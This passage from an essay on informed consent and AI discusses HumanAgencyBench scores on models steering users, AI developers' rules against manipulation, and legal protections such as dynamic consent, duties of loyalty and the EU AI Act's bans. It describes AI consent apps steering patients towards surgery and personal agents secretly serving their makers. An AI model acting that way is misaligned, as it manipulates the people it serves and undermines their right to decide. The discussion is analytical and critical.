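Designers also need to check whether a finished system behaves as they intended. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's ability to shape their own future. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote messages from imaginary users and helped select 500 of them. Another model, o3, then marked each reply by deducting points for specified faults.

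| Test | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepting an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
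| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on value manipulation, scoring 25.1% against 56.2% for Meta's. In that test, the user must choose between something odd they care about, such as palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money. Models lose points for pushing the user towards the ordinary benefit. The examples are silly, but the same tendency would matter in a consent app. A patient who would refuse surgery at any risk above 5% also has unusual priorities, and she needs an app that explains the surgery without pushing her towards more common ones.

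Some of the other scores are harder to interpret. On important decisions, models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something anyway, which lowered their scores. But a recommendation isn't steering, and a model could score well by being unhelpful. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to try to maximise the scores.

People also disagree about what good behaviour is. When 468 people judged 900 of the replies, an individual's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The o3 model's ratings agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58. This makes o3 a reasonable substitute for the average person's judgment, although that judgment may be wrong.

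In the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. These models are now out of date, but a similar change could occur when a hospital switches its consent app to a newer model, so the hospital can't assume that its earlier test results still hold.

For our purposes, the main weakness is that each test scores only one reply. Steering happens over a series of messages, any of which might get a perfect score. A more direct test would give an app the same simulated patients twice, once with instructions from a hospital that profits from surgery and once with instructions from a hospital that doesn't. Any difference in the advice would come from the hospital's interests. The tester could also have the patients refuse the app's recommendation and count how many more times the app tried to persuade them.

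### What developers promise

Many consent apps would probably run on a general-purpose model, so the rules that AI companies write for their models matter too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith, et al., January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices, even dangerous ones, though Claude may express concern.

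Askell and Carlsmith admit that the line between manipulation and legitimate influence is complicated, and offer a rule of thumb. It is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude tries to influence someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out.

The rule gives sensible answers in several of our cases. Our patient would probably be upset to learn that someone had opened with the 91% because a system predicted that she would then agree, but she would hardly mind learning that someone had drawn her a diagram because she finds percentages confusing. The rule is weaker against open pressure, such as the nurse's fifth phone call, because the nurse isn't hiding anything. It also covers only deliberate influence, and a model that regularly flatters people may influence them a great deal even if that isn't its goal.

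The constitution treats manipulation as a matter of honesty, as the list Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* shows. Manipulation isn't one of the hard constraints, the few absolute prohibitions on things like helping to make biological weapons, so Claude has to judge each case. The value manipulation scores aren't evidence of whether this approach works, because the Anthropic models that Sturgeon and colleagues name are older than the January 2026 text.

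OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a new version in February 2025, says that OpenAI's models should help users to "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, that version forbids models to steer people by emphasising some important perspectives and omitting others. Companies that build on the models may adjust their style and give them specialised roles, but may not present an AI as neutral while secretly using it to promote an agenda. OpenAI can withdraw access from companies that break its policies.

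These rules would forbid a consent app from posing as neutral while showing our patient only the studies that favour surgery. They may not stop an app from giving her all the facts in the order most likely to make her agree, or from asking again on a morning when she is in pain. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Neither company's rules help a patient much if the hospital ignores them, because she can't read the instructions the hospital gave its app.

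## Legal and institutional protections, including for people who are never asked

Some protections can help our patient even if she can't tell what instructions the hospital gave its app, because they don't depend on her making a single well-informed choice. They give her more chances to decide, give her someone to represent her interests, or forbid certain conduct regardless of what she has signed. Others protect people who never see a consent form, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car.

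### More than one chance to decide

When 500,000 people joined UK Biobank between 2006 and 2010, they agreed to health research in general. None of them could have known that researchers would train Delphi-2M on their records. This is broad consent, in which participants agree to a type of research and to a system for approving individual studies. It suits predictive research because researchers seldom know in advance what a dataset will reveal. But how well it protects participants depends on the judgment of the people who approve the studies, and its limits are vague. Someone who agreed to "health research" may or may not have agreed to a model that an insurer could use.

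Dynamic consent replaces the single signature with an online account, where a participant can see each proposed use of her data, accept or refuse it, and later change her mind. This partly solves the problem that Steinberg calls radical ignorance. The hospital wouldn't have to explain in March everything its monitoring system might do by September, but it would have to ask our patient again before the system started estimating how much she drinks. But she would get more requests, and people who don't read privacy notices are unlikely to read these either. The hospital would also choose the wording and timing of each request, which could influence her answer.

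In 2015, the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, which lets people decide beforehand how they want to be asked. Our patient might accept all university research on her records, ask to decide on each commercial use, and refuse any attempt to predict how she reacts to messages. She would then get requests only about commercial uses. But someone else has to draw up the categories, and a new kind of inference may not fit any of them.

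Under all three arrangements she can usually withdraw, but withdrawing can't undo what has already happened. A cooling-off period delays the irreversible step. European consumers, for example, can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Suppose our patient would agree to the operation on three mornings out of ten, when her pain is bad. If the hospital uses a system that predicts those mornings to choose when to ask her, she will nearly always say yes. If she must also confirm her answer on a later day that the hospital doesn't choose, the chance that she says yes both times falls to about 30%. In practice it would be higher, because people like to be consistent with their earlier answers.

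A right to cancel protects people less than a duty to ask them again. A customer who does nothing during a 14-day cancellation period keeps the purchase, so the right helps people who regret giving in to pressure but not people who go along without really deciding. Surgery that isn't urgent should go ahead only if the patient confirms the decision when asked again.

Sometimes a patient can try a treatment first. Doctors who treat chronic pain with a spinal cord stimulator usually put in temporary wires, and the patient lives with the device for about a week before deciding on a permanent one. She learns what it feels like, which L. A. Paul argued no description could teach her. But she can't learn in a week whether the relief will last, and most operations don't allow a trial.

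### Someone on her side

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, whom the law expects to act in the interests of the people who rely on them. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies should have similar duties as "information fiduciaries", because people have to trust them with personal information and can't check how they use it. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposing a rule that would bar a company from designing its products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it.

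Richards and Hartzog argued earlier that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is easy to imagine and people have reason to take each request seriously. Surgery usually meets these conditions, but a cookie pop-up meets none of them.

A duty of loyalty deals with steering directly. A court could examine what the hospital was trying to achieve, so our patient wouldn't have to work out what the system was doing to her. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business built on targeted advertising can't put its users first without giving up much of its income. Defining loyalty as acting in her best interests also creates a problem for consent, because a hospital could claim to be loyal while steering our patient into an operation that was good for her. The duty would protect her choice only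 if it also required the hospital to accept a refusal.

A data trust gives the duty to a separate body. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people could pool their legal rights over their data under a trustee, who would negotiate for them. A trustee who can withdraw 100,000 people's data has the bargaining power that a single app user lacks when she objects to a new use of her data. But the trustee's duty is only to the members. If the 1,000 app users who disclosed their illness had formed a trust, the trustee would have owed nothing to the 99,000 whom the company went on to screen, and might even have negotiated a good price for the use of members' data in the screening.

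India's 2023 data protection act provides for consent managers, which are registered companies that give people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent. Rules published in November 2025 require these companies to avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and to be unable to read the data they pass on. Registration was due to open a year later. Consent managers make it easier for people to record and reverse their decisions, but don't help them foresee the consequences.

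Software could also make some of the decisions. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, imagines an AI agent that shares photographs for a user called Alice. The agent needs her permission, and if her friends are in the picture, it needs theirs too, perhaps through their own agents. Singh thinks that, ideally, anyone an action might harm should consent to it.

A hospital that forecasts our patient's answer and acts on it has bypassed her, but an agent that does so at her request is more like a relative with power of attorney, at least for the kind of decision she has handed over. She could sensibly let it reject website cookies or choose which studies may use her records, and keep decisions about her body for herself.

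Someone still has to check that the agent gives consent where it is needed, holds back where it isn't, and respects other people's refusals. Singh regards this as an open research problem. Courts usually examine consent after something has gone wrong, but designers need to assess an agent's decisions in advance.

Our patient couldn't do much of the checking herself. Suppose her agent answers 1,000 requests a year and gets 5% of them wrong. If she checks 20 answers at random, there is a 36% chance that she finds no mistakes. She would have to check 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The pattern of mistakes also matters more than the number. Fifty unwanted permissions for the company that made the agent would be worse than fifty scattered errors, because they would suggest that the agent is serving the company. An independent auditor who can compare thousands of users' agents is much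 more likely than she is to notice such a pattern.

Popular agents would also be attractive targets. A company that learns which wording one agent accepts can use the same wording on everyone who has that agent. It could then influence millions of people's decisions by predicting the responses of only one piece of software.

### Rules she can't sign away

Some protections apply whatever a person agrees to. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation in harmful ways.

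According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, a technique breaks the Act's ban on manipulation only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended any of this, because the ban covers effects as well as aims.

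The ban protects people's welfare better than it protects their right to decide. The hospital that used steering raised the number of patients who agreed from 60 in 100 to 95, so 35 in every 100 made a decision they would not otherwise have made. If their operations were useless, they probably suffered significant harm and the hospital may have broken the law. If the operations did them good, the ban probably doesn't apply, although their consent is just as doubtful.

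The Act's preamble adds that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, for example where the patient has given explicit consent. A hospital that steered a patient into consenting might try to rely on this, but it would be using consent it got through manipulation to excuse that manipulation.

The European Commission's guidelines also exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban, including emotional appeals that are open and accurate. A music service may detect listeners' moods and choose songs to match, as long as it doesn't play them too many depressing ones. Consumer law often judges a practice by its effect on an average consumer, but FPF notes that this test may not help when a system writes a different message for each person.

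The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities began enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since that day, chatbots have also had to tell users they are AI. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others, which would include a typical hospital's consent app.

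Member states had until August 2025 to name a national contact point, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) recorded that most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, mainly because nobody had much experience of applying them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement is only four months old, so it is too early to say how much harm a court will consider significant.

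Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring and emergency triage, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A surgeon's risk calculator is more likely to count as a medical device, which falls under a different annex, so our patient probably couldn't use Article 86 to ask about her 9%.

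It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 kept that general starting date. But the amending regulation (EUR-Lex) postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the right is now in force but covers no systems until then. High-risk systems already in use before the new date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that bought its software in 2026 might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR's right to one would still apply.

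The same amendments added a ban that relies on consent instead of overriding it. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Such an image can be lawful if the person in it has agreed.

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates steering by online platforms. Article 27 requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, and any options for changing them, in their terms and conditions. Few people read terms and conditions, so this helps researchers and regulators more than users. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. A user who chooses that version doesn't have to understand her profile, because the platform no longer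 uses it to decide what to recommend.

But she has to find the option, and the platform has to respect her choice. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easy way to choose such a feed, and to stop switching them back to the profiled one. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for a misleading verification badge and insufficient transparency about advertising and data. The fine did not concern X's recommender.

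Article 38 doesn't cover a hospital's app, but lawmakers could easily adapt the idea. They could require the hospital to offer every patient the same standard explanation, word for word, alongside any personalised one. Our patient could then compare the two.

### People who get no say

Green (2023) argues in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that informed consent has a large gap. People accept that a surgeon needs a patient's permission to expose her to a risk, yet companies expose the public to risks without asking. For example, the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but nobody asks the pedestrians the car might hit.

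Requiring everyone's consent would stop almost any new technology. Suppose each resident of a town has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to self-driving cars, independently of the others. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that all of them agree is 37%. In a town of 10,000, it is about 1 in 22,000. A veto is also worth money, so some residents who don't mind the cars would refuse until they were paid. And nobody could list all the people to ask, since they include future visitors and children who haven't been born.

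If self-driving cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, vetoing them also exposes other people to a greater risk without their consent.

### Research on people who can't be asked

The United States has had rules since 1996 for medical experiments on people who cannot be asked for consent in time. In a trial of a drug for cardiac arrest, for example, the patients will be unconscious, treatment must start within minutes, and nobody knows who will need it next. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to informed consent for such cases.

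The eCFR's current rule, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, allows a review board to approve a trial without the patients' consent only if their lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must offer those patients a prospect of direct benefit. It must also be impracticable without the exception, which means, among other things, that researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand.

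Researchers must then protect the patients in other ways. Before the trial, they consult representatives of the communities involved and publish the plan, with its risks and expected benefits. During the trial, an independent committee monitors the data. If there is time before treatment, the researchers try to ask the patient's legal representative for consent or, failing that, to give a relative the chance to object. As soon as they can, they must tell the patient that she is in the trial and may leave without penalty. They publish the results afterwards.

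FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) calls for researchers to consult the community, but says that a community can't consent for its members. The consultation should be a two-way discussion with the people most likely to end up in the trial, which for cardiac arrest might mean former intensive-care patients and their families. If few people come to a meeting, the review board shouldn't assume that nobody objects. But the board may approve a trial despite objections if it records its reasons, and researchers needn't offer a way to opt out, such as a medical bracelet.

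A trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the mid-2000s was especially controversial. Ambulance crews gave it to badly injured patients, most of whom couldn't consent. Critics could see the case for using it in ambulances, which carried no blood, but objected that the trial continued in hospital, where blood was available. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, a difference that may have been due to chance. People could opt out by wearing a bracelet, but only if they had heard about the trial before they were injured.

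A hospital could use similar rules to test an AI system that decides which unconscious patients should go to surgery first. The rules would be less useful to a company testing cars on public streets, because pedestrians aren't already in mortal danger, may not benefit from the trial, and can leave it only by staying off the streets. They wouldn't help a hospital that steers its patients' decisions, because those patients are awake and the hospital can ask for their consent.

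### Asking a whole society

Green calls the missing permission "societal informed consent". He acknowledges that giving every American a detailed form is impractical, and instead wants elected governments and the public to discuss which uses of AI they will accept. His essay doesn't explain how anyone would know that society had consented.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) lists 16 conditions for introducing a technology whose risks are still uncertain. Those who introduce it should inform the people affected, get approval from democratically legitimate bodies, expand gradually, and let people influence the experiment or leave it. Harm should be reversible, or the people harmed should get compensation. These conditions resemble the rules for emergency research, but democratic approval is a stronger requirement than the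 consultation those rules call for.

A citizens' assembly is one way to find out what people would decide if they had time to learn about a question. The organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, arrange for experts to brief them, and ask for recommendations. In 2017, 64% of the votes in Ireland's assembly supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66% of those voting in a referendum voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

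The two questions were different, but the assembly had been a good guide to the result. This won't always happen. Ireland's assembly had 99 ordinary members, and the views of a purely random group of that size can easily differ from the public's by up to ten percentage points. People who agree to spend their weekends on public policy may also be unusual. The organisers can also steer the members to some extent, since they choose the experts, the order of the evidence and the wording of the final question.

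Ireland held the referendum even though the assembly had already voted. No matter how well its members represented the public, they could only indicate what voters might want.

Even a referendum doesn't give a government the consent of those who vote against the winning side. John Locke based government on consent but held that people consent tacitly by living in a country. Singh describes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that someone who never agreed to anything then has the same obligations as someone who did, so consent makes no difference to what people owe a government. Pitkin thought the better question was whether a government deserves to be obeyed.

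On that view, a vote to allow self-driving cars could be legitimate without everyone's consent. It would matter whether voters had accurate information, whether they could reverse the decision, and whether anyone the cars hit got compensation. "Democratic authorisation" is a more accurate name for this than "societal informed consent". A majority can accept a risk that everyone shares, but it can't agree to our patient's operation for her.

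### Is better consent enough?

In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) identify four ways American lawmakers and reformers respond when consent isn't working. They can define it down, by treating poor consent as valid, as courts do when someone ticks a box under terms she hasn't read. They can abandon it in favour of mandates and bans. They can strengthen its rules, for example by requiring better information. Or they can change the background conditions that made the consent poor, such as inequalities of power and knowledge.

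| Measure | Strategy | What it helps with | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | Define down, unless someone reviews each use | Repeated requests | Unexpected uses |
| Dynamic consent and meta-consent | Strengthen the rules | Consent that goes out of date | Careless answers, poor categories |
| Cooling-off periods and trials | Strengthen the rules | Pressure, bad timing, inexperience | Permanent effects |
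| Consent managers and personal agents | Strengthen the rules | Lack of time | Errors and divided loyalties |
| Duties of loyalty | Partly abandon | Steering she can't detect | Disputes about her best interests |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Abandon | Harmful steering | Steering without significant harm |
| Data trusts | Change conditions | Weak bargaining power | People outside the trust |
| Feeds without profiling | Change conditions | What the platform can exploit | People who keep the default |
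| Emergency research rules | Abandon, with substitutes | People nobody can ask | No veto for the community |
| Assemblies and votes | Change conditions | Risks that everyone shares | People on the losing side |

Some of these classifications are debatable, but the table shows that no measure solves the whole problem. Levinson and Pozen think the argument for keeping consent is weakest where it is mainly a means to some other goal and regularly fails to achieve it, and they suggest data privacy as an example. Banning some uses of data would override people who are happy to exchange their data for free services, but it might protect privacy much better than the current notices do. Surgery is different, because a patient's refusal keeps other people out of her body whether or not it protects her health. So there is a good case for banning some attempts to predict and exploit patients' responses,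 but not for letting hospitals operate on people who refuse.

Levinson and Pozen doubt that reforming the rules of consent will usually be enough. Disclosure requirements often give people too much information, too little or the wrong kind, and they don't reduce the stronger party's power. This is a broad conclusion from a survey of American law, and medicine provides some evidence against it. In randomised trials, decision aids made patients better informed and more likely to choose what fitted their values. But those trials tested tools designed to help patients choose, and a hospital that wants to sell a treatment may not want to use them.

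The hospital that recommended surgery to 600 patients when it would help only 300 did so because it earned money from each operation. A stricter rule about wording would give it a reason to look for new wording. If it earned the same amount whether patients agreed or refused, it would have no financial reason to recommend surgery to the other 300. But lawmakers would need to design the payments carefully, because a hospital with a fixed budget saves money whenever a patient refuses and might steer patients away from operations they need.

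Weaker parties can also gain power by acting together, but they have to give up some individual choice. Levinson and Pozen call this a "consent–consent tradeoff". Their example is the fees that American public-sector unions used to charge employees who hadn't joined. The fees strengthened the unions' bargaining position but overrode the wishes of those who didn't want to pay, and the Supreme Court barred them in 2018. A patients' organisation might face a similar tradeoff if it bargained for a rule that the hospital must never predict how patients will react to what it tells them. The rule would protect thousands of people from steering, but it would also apply to a patient who finds percentages confusing and would have liked a system to prompt her surgeon to draw a diagram.
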